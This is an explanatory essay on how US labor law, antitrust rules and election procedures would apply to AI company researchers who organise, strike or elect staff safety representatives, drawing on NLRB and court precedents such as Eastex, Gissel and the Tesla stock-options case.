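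The National Labor Relations Board gives much less protection to employees who act for customers or the public than to those who act over their own working conditions. In *Orchard Park* (2004), it repeated that concern for the quality of patients' care falls outside the National Labor Relations Act. In *Five Star Transportation* (2007), school bus drivers wrote to a school district to oppose a contract with a new bus company. The Board protected drivers who wrote that they feared worse pay and conditions, but not those who wrote only about the children's safety, even though they were all part of the same campaign.

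This rule is a problem for AI safety campaigners, whose best argument is usually that a model could hurt many strangers. It is also a strange rule for people whose job is safety. A safety researcher could cite *T-Mobile*, where solving customers' problems counted as a condition of work for the staff paid to do it, and argue that her authority to test a model is also a condition of work. But *T-Mobile* concerned a different part of the Act, and nurses are also paid to look after patients. The argument is worth making, but it is too uncertain to risk a job on.

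When a campaign has mixed motives, as many do, the Board looks for its main purpose. A leaflet about exhausting test schedules therefore does not lose protection just because it also mentions human extinction. There is no formula for how much other material the Board will tolerate, and in *Eastex* the Supreme Court declined to say whether the Board's approach was correct.

In the nearest precedent at a technology company, Amazon fired two employees who had organised climate protests and had also spoken up for warehouse staff during the pandemic. The National Labor Relations Board's lawyers thought the dismissals were unlawful because the law protected the warehouse campaign, and said they did not need to decide whether it also protected the climate protests. Amazon settled in 2021, so that question was left undecided.

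### Five safety demands

The table shows how these cases would apply to a group of researchers who are neither supervisors nor managers. The verdicts are predictions, because there is no known ruling on a comparable dispute at an AI developer.

| Demand | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on automating researchers' own jobs | Likely protected | It concerns job security, as in *Kaiser Engineers* |
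| Clear rules for whistleblowers | Likely protected | They decide when the company can discipline staff |
| More people on the safety team | Likely protected if the complaint is about workload; doubtful if it is only about risk to the public | The Board has accepted that an extra colleague can improve working conditions |
| Dropping a model design that is hard to monitor | Doubtful as a request; unprotected if staff refuse the task but stay at work | It may affect researchers' own work, but it is mainly a choice about the product |
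| Halting a training run that may endanger the public | Probably unprotected | It resembles the letters about the schoolchildren |

Researchers can improve their position by saying honestly how a decision affects them. If a training run requires the safety team to be on call every weekend, or is meant to produce a system that will replace them, a demand to halt it moves into the doubtful category. This explanation belongs in the original letter, because it will be much less convincing if it first appears after a dismissal.

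Demands about politics are riskier. Gaskins thinks Amazon employees had no protection when they asked the company to stop donating to politicians who deny climate change. OpenAI staff who complained about Greg Brockman's donations may also have been unprotected.

Protection also depends on how employees make their case. In *Labor Board v. Electrical Workers* (1953), usually called *Jefferson Standard*, technicians at a television station in Charlotte, North Carolina, were in a dispute with their employer over a new contract. Some of them printed 5,000 handbills that asked whether Charlotte was a "second-class city" and attacked the quality of the station's programmes, but did not mention the dispute. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the company could fire those technicians for disloyalty.

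Employees who appeal to the public today must connect what they say to a labor dispute, and must not be so disloyal, reckless or maliciously untruthful that they lose protection. Federal courts disagree about how to judge disloyalty. As Gaskins explains, the Eighth Circuit asks whether employees attacked the company's labor practices or disparaged its product. The D.C. Circuit gives more weight to whether they were seeking support or simply trying to cause harm.

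A researcher who tells a newspaper that her employer's model is unsafe is almost by definition disparaging the product, so her case could depend on which court hears it. The company may have some influence over that, because it can challenge a Board order in the D.C. Circuit or in any circuit where it does business, which for a large developer means nearly all of them. Whistleblower laws may protect her separately.

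### Are two employees enough?

According to Alexander's essay on Astral Codex Ten, two employees with a sign already have the rights that go with concerted activity. The NLRB's *Employee Rights* confirms that two is enough, saying the agency protects two or more employees who act together over their working conditions without a union. One person can also qualify by trying to start group action or by taking a group's complaint to management.

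Open Casebook's *Self-Organization and Protected Concerted Activity* describes a well-known example. Employees of Washington Aluminum, who had no union, walked out of a machine shop because the company had not heated it properly, and the company fired them. The Board found that the Act protected the walkout, and in 1962 the Supreme Court agreed.

The law protects concerted activity only when the people involved are employees under the Act and act over a protected subject by protected means. Alexander's description of concerted activity as two or more workers doing anything "vaguely labor-activism-shaped" is too broad. Holding a sign would not protect two research directors, or two engineers who only want to stop a dangerous release.

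He also says that winning official status would restrict a union's ability to campaign on causes outside the workplace, which is only partly true. A recognised union can still lobby and protest, but it may not hold up a contract by insisting on subjects that the law does not require the employer to negotiate, which probably include a model's design. An unrecognised group cannot require the company to negotiate over anything, so it gives up little by seeking recognition.

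### Do strikers over wider safety lose only their protection from dismissal?

Alexander argues that employees may strike over any safety issue, but lose their protection against being fired if the issue has no connection with the workplace. This is roughly right, because "unprotected" does not mean "illegal". According to *Labor Law*, a case note in the Michigan Law Review, the Supreme Court held in 1960 that a union could be bargaining in good faith even while its members, who were insurance agents, used unprotected harassing tactics.

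A company that may fire an employee for striking may also demote her or cut her bonus, and the Board will not help her. If a union strikes despite a no-strike clause in its contract, the company can usually sue the union for breach of contract.

The law also bars a union from striking to make its employer stop doing business with another company that is the real target. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, American dockworkers refused to handle Soviet cargo, and in 1982 the Supreme Court held that this was an illegal boycott even though their motive was political. Anthropic staff who struck to make Anthropic cut off a cloud provider because it also served a reckless competitor could violate the same rule.

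Employees who stop work altogether may be protected, but those who stage a partial strike, refusing one assignment while staying at work and collecting their pay, generally are not. Researchers who object to building a hard-to-monitor model will naturally want to refuse that project and continue their other work. Legally, this is one of the worst ways to object, even if they have a good workplace reason.

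It also matters whether the employer can grant what the strikers want. In a footnote to *Eastex*, the U.S. Supreme Court suggested that employees might have less right to use economic pressure over something their employer does not control. Gaskins recounts how the Board's general counsels disagreed about this after two national protests in which immigrants and their supporters stayed away from work. In 2006 the general counsel concluded that the stoppage was unprotected because employers did not control immigration policy. In 2017 a general counsel concluded that employers could at least lobby for a different policy, and that this was enough.

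A strike to stop OpenAI's own training run would pass that test, but the law probably wouldn't protect it because of its subject. A strike for an international treaty to pause AI might fail the test and also be unprotected because of its subject. These answers could change if the Board's majority changes, particularly since the D.C. Circuit ruled in December 2025 that the President may remove Board members at will.

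Even protected strikers can lose their positions for a while, because a 1938 Supreme Court decision lets employers hire permanent replacements for employees who strike over pay or conditions. The strikers remain employees, and the company must offer them suitable vacancies as they arise unless they have found equivalent work elsewhere. Alexander's footnote on this wrongly says that the company can fire them because their jobs are taken.

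The law gives more protection to employees who strike over an employer's unfair labor practice, such as firing an organiser. They are entitled to their jobs back when they offer to return, even if the company has to dismiss their replacements. This is probably one reason the guards' union called its September vote an unfair labor practice strike vote.

A dozen leading researchers who strike together may be safe because they are hard to replace, even if the law does not protect them. A striker whose colleagues go back to work after two days can rely on that much less.

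### Can staff at rival companies agree on a slowdown?

American antitrust law forbids companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a private pact between OpenAI and Anthropic to slow their research could break this rule. Astral Codex Ten suggests that staff groups could make the deal instead, because the law scrutinises unions less. Its plan for researchers at both companies to refuse to build a looped transformer depends on this claim.

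Antitrust law has an exemption for labor. Without one, an ordinary strike might count as a conspiracy to withhold work, so Congress protected unions in the Clayton Act of 1914 and the Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932. The Supreme Court held in 1941 that the protection applies as long as a union acts in its own interest and does not combine with non-labor groups. Courts have added a narrower exemption for some agreements between unions and employers, since collective bargaining would otherwise be impossible. Three Supreme Court cases show where the protection ends.

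*Allen Bradley* (1945) concerned an electricians' union in New York City. Contractors there agreed to buy equipment only from local manufacturers that employed the union's members, and those manufacturers agreed to sell in the city only to contractors that also employed them. Outside manufacturers lost the market and prices rose. The Court said the union could have pursued these aims by itself, but it lost its antitrust exemption by joining businesses in a scheme to control the market.

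In *Pennington* (1965), a small coal company accused the miners' union of agreeing with large operators to impose high wages on small mines and drive them out of business. The Supreme Court held that a union may seek the same wages everywhere on its own initiative, but that it loses its antitrust exemption if it promises one group of employers that it will impose those terms on their competitors.

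In *Jewel Tea*, decided the same day, the Court reached the opposite result. Butchers' unions in Chicago had negotiated contracts that stopped shops from selling fresh meat after 6 p.m., and a supermarket chain wanted to sell it later. The Court upheld the restriction. According to the lead opinion, selling hours were closely tied to the butchers' own working hours and workload, and the unions had bargained for the limit for their own reasons, not on behalf of rival shops.

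Alexander's plan is legally safest if the two staff groups devise it themselves, each threatens only its own employer, and both are trying to protect their members' jobs from automation. If they act only to protect humanity, it is harder to argue that they are acting in their own interest as workers. No court is known to have decided such a case. Including senior managers would make the plan legally riskier, because a court might then doubt that these were labor groups.

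The danger is much greater if executives are involved. Alexander recommends the plan partly for cases where executives want to slow down but their "hands are tied". If Sam Altman quietly asked OpenAI's researchers to arrange matters with Anthropic's, a court could see two companies using their staff to make an agreement they could not make themselves. This would look a lot like *Allen Bradley*. If OpenAI accepted a limit on condition that its staff group secured the same one at Anthropic, the relevant precedent would be *Pennington*. Alexander recognises the risk of a "nod-and-wink deal" but expects weak sanctions. That seems too relaxed, because antitrust plaintiffs can recover three times their losses and prosecutors can bring criminal charges over the worst agreements.

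His claim that recognised unions would have more freedom to act is stronger. A union that represented staff at both companies could negotiate with them together if both agreed, and *Jewel Tea* would offer some protection for terms on workload or job losses. Neither company would have to discuss a model's architecture.

The staff groups could also lobby together. *Pennington* held that joint efforts to influence public officials do not break antitrust law, even if they are intended to reduce competition. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore jointly ask Congress for a limit on looped transformers that would also bind Meta. But under *Eastex*, they would be protected from dismissal for the request only if they connected it to their own jobs.

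## Holding the election

Once staff have decided what a representative may do and under which legal form, they need to fill the post in a way that both losing candidates and management will accept. Four existing systems can serve as models. The National Labor Relations Board runs votes on whether staff want a union. Washington State requires safety committees with elected members, under the Washington Administrative Code's *Establish and conduct safety committees* (2002). The other two models are Britain's *Health and Safety (Consultation with Employees) Regulations 1996* and Germany's *Works Constitution Act*.

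| | Board union election | Washington safety committee | British safety representatives | German works council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | The Board's regional office | The employer | The employer | An electoral board of staff |
| Who votes | Employees in the bargaining unit | Employees | Employees in the group concerned | Employees aged 16 or over, and agency staff assigned for over three months |
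| Who can stand | Unions, not individuals | Employees | Members of the group | Adult voters with six months' service |
| Secret ballot | Yes | No rule | No rule | Yes |
| Term | None; the union stays until it loses majority support | One year at most | No set length | Four years |
| Vacancy | The union's own rules | New election before the next meeting | No rule | A substitute, normally from the same list |

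The Washington rule already applies to some frontier developers. It covers any employer with at least 11 people on the same shift at one location, and Google and Meta both have large offices near Seattle. The committees it requires review accident investigations and inspection reports and do not oversee AI models, but at least half of each committee's members must be elected. No oversight body at these companies is known to have that large a share of elected members.

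### Calling the vote and listing the voters

German law makes it hard for an employer to prevent an election by ignoring it. The outgoing works council appoints an electoral board of three or more voters at least ten weeks before its term ends. If a company has never had a council, any three employees can call a meeting to elect the board. If this doesn't produce a board, three employees can ask a labour court to appoint one.

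American union organisers usually collect signatures from far more than the 30% of workers the Board requires. Engadget's *The Internet Archive's workers are unionizing* reports that over 80 of the Archive's 124 eligible workers had signed when they asked the founder for recognition and filed for a Board election as a fallback. Staff at the Wikimedia Foundation, which had refused recognition, won their Board election by 158 votes to 14.

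No American statute provides for electing someone to an AI safety role. If the vote is for a council that negotiates with the company, staff should call it themselves because of the ban on employer domination. The company can more safely organise a vote for a panel that makes its own decisions.

The organisers then need a list of voters, fixed on the day they call the election. It should include everyone the representative will speak for, whereas the DeepMind vote in May was of union members. In November 2026, all UK staff of Rockstar Games, which makes Grand Theft Auto, could vote on whether a union should be recognised. About 1,600 people were eligible, according to LBC's *Staff at Grand Theft Auto developer Rockstar begin union recognition vote*. Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026) reported a turnout of 93.2%, with 75.3% voting against,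 which means the union got roughly 370 votes. A poll of the union's members alone would presumably have suggested an easy win.

Before a Board election, the employer must give the union a list of the voters' names and home addresses, along with any personal phone numbers and email addresses it has for them. A staff group that runs its own vote has no right to this list, so it needs the company's cooperation or has to build one itself, which is difficult at a company with thousands of employees.

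Contractors should probably be allowed to vote if the developer directs their daily work. The German three-month rule is a sensible threshold. It would include agency staff who spend half a year trying to break a model's safeguards, but not a consultant who visits for two weeks.

**Foreign offices** are harder to include in an election. The Board cannot hold a vote in London or Zurich, and under German law each workplace elects its own council. Separate elections make sense for pay and hours because each country has its own employment law. But offices share the same models, and the people who tested a model may work in a different country from the executives who release it. A role that deals only with model releases should therefore have a single worldwide electorate, if local lawyers see no obstacle.

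### Constituencies and candidates

A safety team is a small part of a frontier developer's workforce, so its members may want a seat of their own. German law has a precedent for protecting minorities. On any council with three or more members, the gender in the minority must get at least its proportional share of seats. The Act also says a council should, as far as possible, include people from different departments and types of job.

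If a company reserves a seat for safety staff but lets every employee vote for it, the rest of the company can choose whichever safety researcher is least likely to cause trouble. Limiting the vote to safety staff lets them choose their own representative, but management decides who works in the safety team and could move people in or out of it. The rules should define safety staff by the work they do and freeze the list when the organisers call the vote.

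Nomination should be easy. In a German workplace with thousands of voters, 50 signatures are enough to put forward a list of candidates, so a safety team of 250 could nominate a list without signatures from anyone else. The University of Washington, which holds safety committee elections under the state's rules, requires that every employee be able to nominate as well as vote.

Managers should not stand for election. German law generally excludes executives from both voting and standing, including anyone who can hire and dismiss staff on their own authority. In doubtful cases the criteria are rank and then pay, and the final test is a salary of three times an official reference figure. Pay would be a poor guide at a frontier developer, where many researchers who manage no one earn more than executives elsewhere.

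A better rule would bar anyone who can hire or discipline a voter or set their pay from standing. A research lead who only sets technical direction could stand. In America there is also a legal reason for the rule. Supervisors generally act for the employer, so a supervisor who sits on a staff-founded council could expose the company to a charge of interfering with it. The rule would exclude some people who know a great deal about the risks, but the council could still ask them for advice.

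### Campaigning and voting in secret

The British regulations contain few rules on procedure, but they help candidates. Under British law, employers must give candidates reasonable paid time off to campaign and must not punish anyone for standing or voting. What managers may say during the campaign is a separate legal question.

An AI developer should also avoid holding the vote during a big model release or just before staff can sell shares. Rockstar's two-week ballot opened a week before Grand Theft Auto VI went on sale, and nobody can tell whether the launch affected the result.

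The organisers can use company chat to announce dates and publish candidates' statements, but voters shouldn't discuss their choices there. Employers can usually read messages on their own systems, and messages sometimes leak. Lovely's report on Greg Brockman's political donations was based on internal OpenAI Slack messages.

Single sign-on, the company login that opens every internal system, is riskier. Suppose the login system records that an engineer opened the voting site at 14:03, and the site stores a ballot at 14:04. Anyone with both records can match the engineer to the ballot. The login records alone show who voted, and a manager could use them to pressure people who haven't.

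It is safer to have an outside firm send each voter a one-time code by post or personal email. The firm should delete the record linking codes to names before it opens the ballots. Voters should use their own phones, because developers tend to monitor company laptops for leaks. If the organisers don't have voters' personal addresses, they could use single sign-on to confirm that someone is on the voter list, provided the firm stores the ballots separately and never gives its logs to the company. The Board avoids the problem by using polling places and postal ballots, and Congress has barred it for years from spending money on electronic voting.

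The outside firm would act as returning officer, running the vote and declaring the result. It should take instructions from an election committee of staff who are not candidates, and never from the human resources department. In Germany the employer pays for the election, but an American staff group that founds its own council should pay the firm with its own money, because employer funding could be unlawful support.

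### Counting the same ballots in two ways

The voting method can decide whether safety staff get a representative. The following example is invented, except for the workforce of 4,500, which is The Information's July 2026 estimate for OpenAI.

The company's 4,500 staff, 250 of whom work in safety, are electing five representatives. Voters rank as many of the seven candidates as they like. Two of the candidates, Amir and Beth, work in safety. Of the 3,600 people who vote, 680 put Amir or Beth first and rank none of the other five candidates. These 680 voters include 230 safety staff and 450 people from elsewhere in the company. The remaining 2,920 voters rank the other five candidates above Amir and Beth.

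Under **plurality**, the five candidates with the most first choices win. **Single transferable vote** (STV) also uses the lower rankings. A candidate needs a quota, which is the number of valid ballots divided by one more than the number of seats, rounded down, plus one:

quota = 3,600 ÷ (5 + 1) + 1 = 601

At most five candidates can reach the quota of 601 votes. When a candidate exceeds the quota, the surplus goes to the next choices of that candidate's voters. If no one else reaches the quota, the last-place candidate is eliminated, and that candidate's ballots go to the voters' next choices at full value.

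| Candidate | First choices | After Carla's surplus moves | After Beth drops out | Plurality | STV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 700 | 601 | 601 | Wins | Wins |
| Dev | 590 | 590 | 590 | Wins | Wins |
| Farid | 580 | 580 | 580 | Wins | Wins |
| Gwen | 560 | 560 | 560 | Wins | Loses |
| Ewa | 490 | 589 | 589 | Wins | Wins |
| Amir (safety) | 380 | 380 | 680 | Loses | Wins |
| Beth (safety) | 300 | 300 | – | Loses | Loses |

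Under plurality, safety staff get no seat because their supporters split between two candidates. Under STV, Carla has 99 more votes than she needs, and they all go to Ewa because Carla's supporters all ranked Ewa second. Beth then drops out, her 300 votes go to Amir, and he passes the quota. Gwen is now last and drops out too, which leaves three candidates for the last three seats.

Giving each voter five equal votes, as many organisations do, would not help the safety staff. The five other candidates would get 2,920 votes each, and Amir and Beth would get 680 each, so about 81% of the voters would fill every seat.

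STV helps a minority that has supporters elsewhere in the company. The 230 safety staff who voted were 371 short of a quota, so they won only because hundreds of colleagues agreed with them. In practice, safety staff might not find that many supporters. Korbak and colleagues count 394 OpenAI employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier", which would also have fallen short of the quota, though a secret ballot might reveal more support.

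A five-seat body at an AI developer should therefore probably reserve one seat for safety staff, who alone would vote for it, and fill the other four by single transferable vote. A safety employee's vote would then carry about four times the weight of anyone else's, because 250 safety staff would choose one representative and the 4,250 other employees would choose four. This is unequal, but the reserved seat exists to bring safety staff's knowledge to management.

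German law would give the same workforce a much larger council, with 27 members for 4,001 to 4,500 voters. Executives do not count toward the number of voters, but the company would need at least 500 of them to reduce the council to 25 members. These figures assume that everyone works at one site.

A larger council also makes it easier for a small group to win a seat. In German works council elections, voters choose between lists of candidates, and the d'Hondt method gives each list seats roughly in proportion to its votes. If everyone else voted for one rival list, a safety list would win five of the 27 seats with 680 votes, and one seat with only the 230 votes of the safety staff. But if only one list stands, the candidates with the most votes win, so safety staff who agreed to join a common list could win no seats.

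However, 27 people are too many to read the secret test results of an unreleased model. German law partly addresses this by requiring a council of that size to form a committee of nine for daily business. The committee consists of the council's chairperson, its vice-chairperson and seven members whom the council elects by secret ballot, normally in proportion to the lists. A committee like this could handle the confidential papers.

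### Publishing the result and filling vacancies

The German electoral board counts the votes in public, records the result in writing and sends a copy to the employer. British employers only have to tell staff who their representatives are and which group each one represents. An AI developer's election committee should publish the number of eligible voters, the turnout, the spoiled ballots and every stage of the count. It should not break the results down by team, because colleagues could easily work out who voted for whom in an office with four safety researchers.

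The rules should also name someone outside the company to hear complaints, and set a deadline for making them. German voters have two weeks to challenge an election in a labour court. Thompsons, a British law firm that acts for unions, pointed out that the draft 1996 regulations did not cover disputes over how an election was conducted.

Representatives at AI companies are likely to leave early, since competitors constantly recruit researchers. If Amir resigned and the runner-up took his seat, it would go to Gwen, whom none of his supporters ranked. Recounting the original ballots without Amir would be better, and would give the seat to Beth with 680 votes. The German rule has a similar effect because substitutes come first from the departing member's own list. Washington's by-elections let staff choose again, but organising one before the next meeting could be tiresome in a company of 4,500.

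Four years is too long a term for a company that grows this fast. If OpenAI had held an election in November 2023, when it had about 770 employees, at most about one in six of its July 2026 staff could have voted in it. German law requires a new election if, two years after the last one, the workforce has grown or shrunk by half and by at least 50 people. A one-year term, as in Washington, leaves a representative little time to learn the job before campaigning again, so two years seems about right.

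In Germany, a quarter of the employees eligible to vote can ask a labour court to remove a works council member, but only for a grave breach of duty; unhappiness with a decision is not enough. Where employees have no such court to turn to, a company could let a fifth of eligible voters demand a recall ballot, held at least 30 days later. The delay would give employees time to calm down after a crisis such as Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI.

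### Filling the post without an election

**Appointment by the board** lets the board look for someone who understands the tests, can keep secrets and is willing to do the work, whereas an election may reward popularity. But the board can pick someone agreeable, and staff have no way to replace that person. The Washington model is a compromise in which the employer can choose up to half of the committee, and the committee then elects its own chair. Oregon allows the committee's staff members to be volunteers, according to a checklist from Oregon OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency. Volunteering is quick, but the volunteers may be whoever a manager encouraged to come forward.

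**Selection by lot** is the hardest method for management to influence, because nobody can campaign and there is no likely winner to promise favours to. It also avoids favouring people who are already well known in the company. But someone chosen at random has no mandate, may not want the job, and cannot be voted out for doing it badly. A draw could also miss the safety team, which in the invented company would happen about 75% of the time if five names were drawn. The organisers could fix that by drawing one name from safety and four from the rest.

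Drawing lots is probably more useful for smaller tasks, such as choosing the staff who watch the vote count. Similarly, under German law, when two electoral boards cannot agree on a mediator to decide which employees are executives, each proposes someone and they draw lots to choose between the two.

Under **nomination from staff**, employees would put forward several names and the board would choose among them. This could work well for a board observer, because investors and directors would be more willing to share papers with someone they had accepted. Staff should list only people they would all be happy with. The board should have no right to ask for another list, because it could then keep refusing until staff offered the person it wanted.

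Staff can also elect delegates who then choose the representatives. German companies can fill the staff seats on their supervisory boards this way, with one delegate for every 90 voters, according to a translation of the law published by Deutsche Flagge, the German shipping administration. The law halves any number of delegates above 25 and gives each remaining delegate two votes, so a site with 4,500 voters would have 25 delegates instead of 50. Twenty-five delegates can question the candidates far more carefully than thousands of busy employees would. They are also much easier to lobby, and management would know whom to approach.

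Election is still the best default for choosing someone who claims to speak for staff, because the other methods cannot show that staff support that person. Appointment makes more sense for a technical adviser, who doesn't need a mandate from staff.

### Signs of a badly run vote

These problems do not prove that anyone cheated, but voters should ask about them before they accept the result:

- The human resources department keeps the voter list, or chooses the people who count.
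- A reorganisation moves people out of the safety team after the organisers have called the vote.
- Candidates withdraw after private meetings with managers, or there is only one candidate for each seat.
- Managers remind particular people to vote, which suggests that somebody can see who has not.
- Voters use the company login, and nobody can explain what it records.
- The announcement gives a percentage but leaves out how many people could vote and how many did.
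- No candidate can send an observer to the count or ask for a recount.
- The organisers decide how to break a tie or fill a vacancy only after they know who would benefit.

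## What the employer may say, threaten or promise before the vote

Even a secret, correctly counted vote can be unfair, for instance if managers spend the month before it hinting that staff will lose their shares. American law lets an employer argue against a union as hard as it likes, but forbids it to threaten or bribe voters. Section 8(a)(1) of the NLRA makes it an unfair labor practice "to interfere with, restrain, or coerce employees" who use their rights to organise and act together. Section 8(c), which Congress added in 1947, protects "any views, argument, or opinion" that contains "no threat of reprisal or force or promise of benefit".

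A chief executive may therefore tell staff that unionizing would be a mistake, that the union has a poor record elsewhere and that he hopes they vote no. When his meaning is less clear, the test is how a reasonable employee would understand his words, regardless of whether he meant to frighten anyone or succeeded in doing so.

### Predictions, gifts and the stricter rule for elections

Most of the hard cases are about predictions. The Supreme Court's leading decision, *Gissel* (1969), partly concerned a wire company in Holyoke, Massachusetts. When the Teamsters began organising its 14 wire weavers in 1965, the president reminded them that a strike in 1952 had almost ruined the company. He said that another strike could close the plant, since the parent company had plenty of capacity elsewhere, and that people of their age and skills might not find other work. A company cartoon showed a grave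 for the firm among the headstones of others that unions had supposedly put out of business. The union lost the election by seven votes to six.

The Court held that these were threats. A prediction must be "carefully phrased on the basis of objective fact" and concern consequences outside the employer's control. The president had no basis for assuming a strike, because the union had not yet demanded anything, and he admitted that he could not blame unions for the other closures. The Court added that employees depend on their employer for a living, so they notice hints that an outsider would miss. An AI developer that warns that investors will pull out over a union therefore needs some evidence, such as a clause in a funding agreement. If the company would decide the outcome, the warning is probably a threat.

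An employer can also break the law by granting benefits before a vote. In *Exchange Parts* (1964), a company in Fort Worth, Texas, that rebuilt car parts held a dinner for employees three weeks before a union vote. A vice-president offered them an extra day off and let them choose whether to take it on their birthdays. A later letter announced longer vacations and better overtime pay in holiday weeks, and pointed out that the company, not the union, filled their pay envelopes. The union lost. The benefits were permanent and involved no threats, but the Supreme Court saw "a fist inside the velvet glove", because employees would understand that the company could also stop granting benefits.

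The safest course for an employer is to act as if no vote were coming, which means going ahead with a pay rise it had already planned but not adding a new one. In February, the NLRB (2026) dismissed a complaint that Amazon had promised improvements to Career Choice, its education benefit, to keep staff from choosing a union. Amazon had announced the same improvements two months before the alleged promise, and the complaint did not allege that the first announcement had an unlawful motive. A developer that announces a tender offer before anyone calls a vote is in a similar position, but it will have to explain the timing if it waits until the last two weeks of the campaign.

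An employer can comply with section 8(c) and still have a favourable result set aside, because the Board holds elections to a higher standard. In *General Shoe* (1948), the president of a shoe company in Tennessee summoned employees to his office in small groups the day before the vote and read each group a fierce speech against the union. Foremen had also campaigned at employees' homes. The speech contained no threat or promise, so it was not an unfair labor practice. The Board set the result aside anyway, because it tries to run elections in conditions "as nearly ideal as possible". A related rule bars both sides from making speeches to assembled staff on working time in the 24 hours before the vote.

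### Questions, surveillance and compulsory meetings

Managers do not automatically break the law by asking about a union. Since *Rossmore House* (1984), the Board has considered all the circumstances, including who asked, where, what they wanted to know and whether the employee already supported the union openly. A team lead can probably ask a known organiser over lunch how the campaign is going, but a human resources director who calls a junior researcher into her office to ask who attended Tuesday's meeting risks breaking the law.

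An employer can break the law by surveying staff on whether they want a union. Under a 1967 Board decision, the purpose of the poll must be to check the union's claim to a majority, and the employer must tell staff so, promise not to retaliate and use a secret ballot. It must also not have created a coercive atmosphere in other ways. AI developers that survey morale every few weeks would be safer leaving the union out of the questionnaire, particularly since people in a team of six are unlikely to believe that their answers are anonymous.

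**Surveillance** of organising is unlawful, and so is giving employees the impression that managers are watching. A manager may notice what people do openly in the lobby, but may not sit outside an organising meeting and take names. According to OnLabor (2024), a judge found that Amazon had watched employees' union activities and threatened to close its warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama, before votes there.

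Monitoring for leaks gives frontier developers far more information about their staff than a factory owner had in 1948. Security monitoring that began before the campaign and covers all staff equally is probably lawful, but searching the same logs for the word "union" is not. Asking a language model to summarise "what people are worried about" in staff chat could have much the same effect as that search. Managers can also reveal surveillance by making a friendly remark about a meeting they had no ordinary way of knowing about.

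The law is least stable on **compulsory meetings**. For 76 years an employer could order staff to attend a talk against unions during working hours and discipline anyone who stayed away. The Board ended this in November 2024 in a case against Amazon. NLRB's *Board Rules Captive-Audience Meetings Unlawful* explains that forcing employees to attend under threat of discipline tends to coerce them, whatever the speaker says. Employers may still hold voluntary meetings. According to the law firm Foley Hoag's *After Nearly Eight Decades Of Lawful Captive-Audience Meetings, Employers Are Now Prohibited* (2024), the company must tell staff in advance what the meeting is about, that attendance is voluntary, that staying away has no consequences and that it will not record who attends. An all-hands call could break the last condition if the software logs every participant.

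A second ruling from the same month, *Siren Retail*, concerned Starbucks. As Mondaq's *NLRB General Counsel Requests Reversal Of Ban On Employer “Captive Audience” Meetings* explains, employers had been free for about 40 years to tell staff that a union would end their direct dealings with managers. The Board now judges such statements case by case and expects them to be based on objective facts.

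Both rulings still appeared to stand in December 2026, but the Board may soon overrule them. Republicans have had a three-to-one majority since August, and by tradition the Board needs three votes to overrule a precedent. In a memorandum on 26 August, its general counsel, Crystal Carey, asked the Board to restore the old rules on compulsory meetings and, according to Mondaq's *NLRB General Counsel Issues Memorandum Asking Board To Overturn Biden-Era Precedent*, on predictions about what a union would change.

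The new majority had overturned one precedent by then. On 23 September it made it easier to discipline employees for abusive outbursts during protected activity. Bass, Berry & Sims' *NLRB Restores Employer-Friendly Discipline Standard For Worker Outbursts* (2026) describes this as the majority's first such change and says more will probably follow. Legal 500's *New NLRB Initiatives Signal Shifting Enforcement Priorities Under GC Carey* (2026), dated 19 November, lists the compulsory-meetings ruling among the decisions that Carey is targeting, and says that such precedents bind until the Board replaces them. No later decision replacing them has turned up. Mondaq's *A New NLRB Majority* says the reversals are likely to come unevenly over one to two years, because the Board has to wait for suitable cases.

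A precedent that the general counsel dislikes offers staff little assurance, because no court can review her decision to drop a charge. Even if the law supports an employee who complains now about a compulsory meeting, there may be nobody willing to argue the case.

State law may protect employees who skip such meetings. National Law Review's *Top Five Labor Law Developments for September 2026* (2026) counts 15 states, including California, New York and Washington, that bar employers from punishing them. Employers are challenging these laws on free-speech grounds and because federal law may override them. A federal judge temporarily blocked California's law in September 2025, so staff in San Francisco would be safer checking whether it is in force before they walk out of a meeting.

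Some staff at xAI may no longer be covered by the Board, because xAI now belongs to the same group as SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. The Board had accused SpaceX of firing eight engineers over an open letter that criticised Musk. The Los Angeles Times' *Labor board gives up oversight of SpaceX in victory for Musk* (2026) reported that the Board dropped the case in February 2026, after the agency that handles railways and airlines claimed jurisdiction over SpaceX. The law that agency applies gives weaker protection to employees who act together. The argument was that rockets fly through the air on their way to space. That is hard to extend to people who train language models, but no ruling on xAI's own staff is known.

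### Elon Musk's post about stock options

The closest precedent on equity comes from Tesla's car plant in Fremont, California, where the United Auto Workers (UAW) began a campaign in 2016. In May 2018 a Twitter user who did not work for Tesla asked Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, about unions. Musk replied that nothing was stopping the Tesla team from voting for one, then added, "But why pay union dues & give up stock options for nothing?" Two days later another user asked whether he was threatening to take benefits away. Musk answered that the UAW did that, and later said that the union had no individual share ownership at any other company.

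The UAW filed a charge over the first post. An administrative law judge found the post unlawful in 2019, and in March 2021 the Board agreed unanimously and ordered Tesla to have it deleted. The Board also found that Tesla had questioned employees coercively, fired one union supporter and disciplined another (NLRB, 2021). Two of the three members were Republicans (Bloomberg Law, *Tesla Is Ordered to Rehire Worker, Make Musk Delete Tweet*, 2021), so the decision was not partisan.

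In *Tesla, Inc. v. NLRB* (2023), three Fifth Circuit judges upheld the order. Tesla argued that an employer no longer has sole control over pay once there is a union to bargain with. The judges replied that the post did not mention bargaining or suggest that anyone but Tesla would end the options. They compared it with a 1963 case in which a company said its profit-sharing plan would stop if the union came in. Musk's explanations did not change the result, because they came days later and nobody could tell whether the people who read the first post had also read them. Tesla's record of breaking labour law also made it more natural to read the post as a threat. Musk would probably have been within his rights if he had written that the two sides might trade options away in negotiations.

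That ruling no longer counts as law. Tesla asked the full court to rehear the case, and the court threw out the panel's decision. In October 2024 it ruled for Tesla by nine votes to eight. Cory Wilson, one of the three judges who had upheld the order, switched sides. The Fifth Circuit's *Tesla, Inc. v. NLRB* (2024) assumed, without deciding, that the post was an unlawful threat, and held that the Board still could not order Tesla to delete it. The court reasoned that the government may destroy things like obscene material, but should answer bad speech on public questions with more speech.

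The eight dissenters thought it incoherent to rule on a remedy without first deciding whether there was a violation. They argued that the Constitution stops protecting an employer's words when they become a coercive threat, so the court had skipped the decisive question. Their argument seems the stronger one. Catharina Haynes, one of the other nine judges, agreed only with the result, so no majority of the court adopted the reasoning about free speech.

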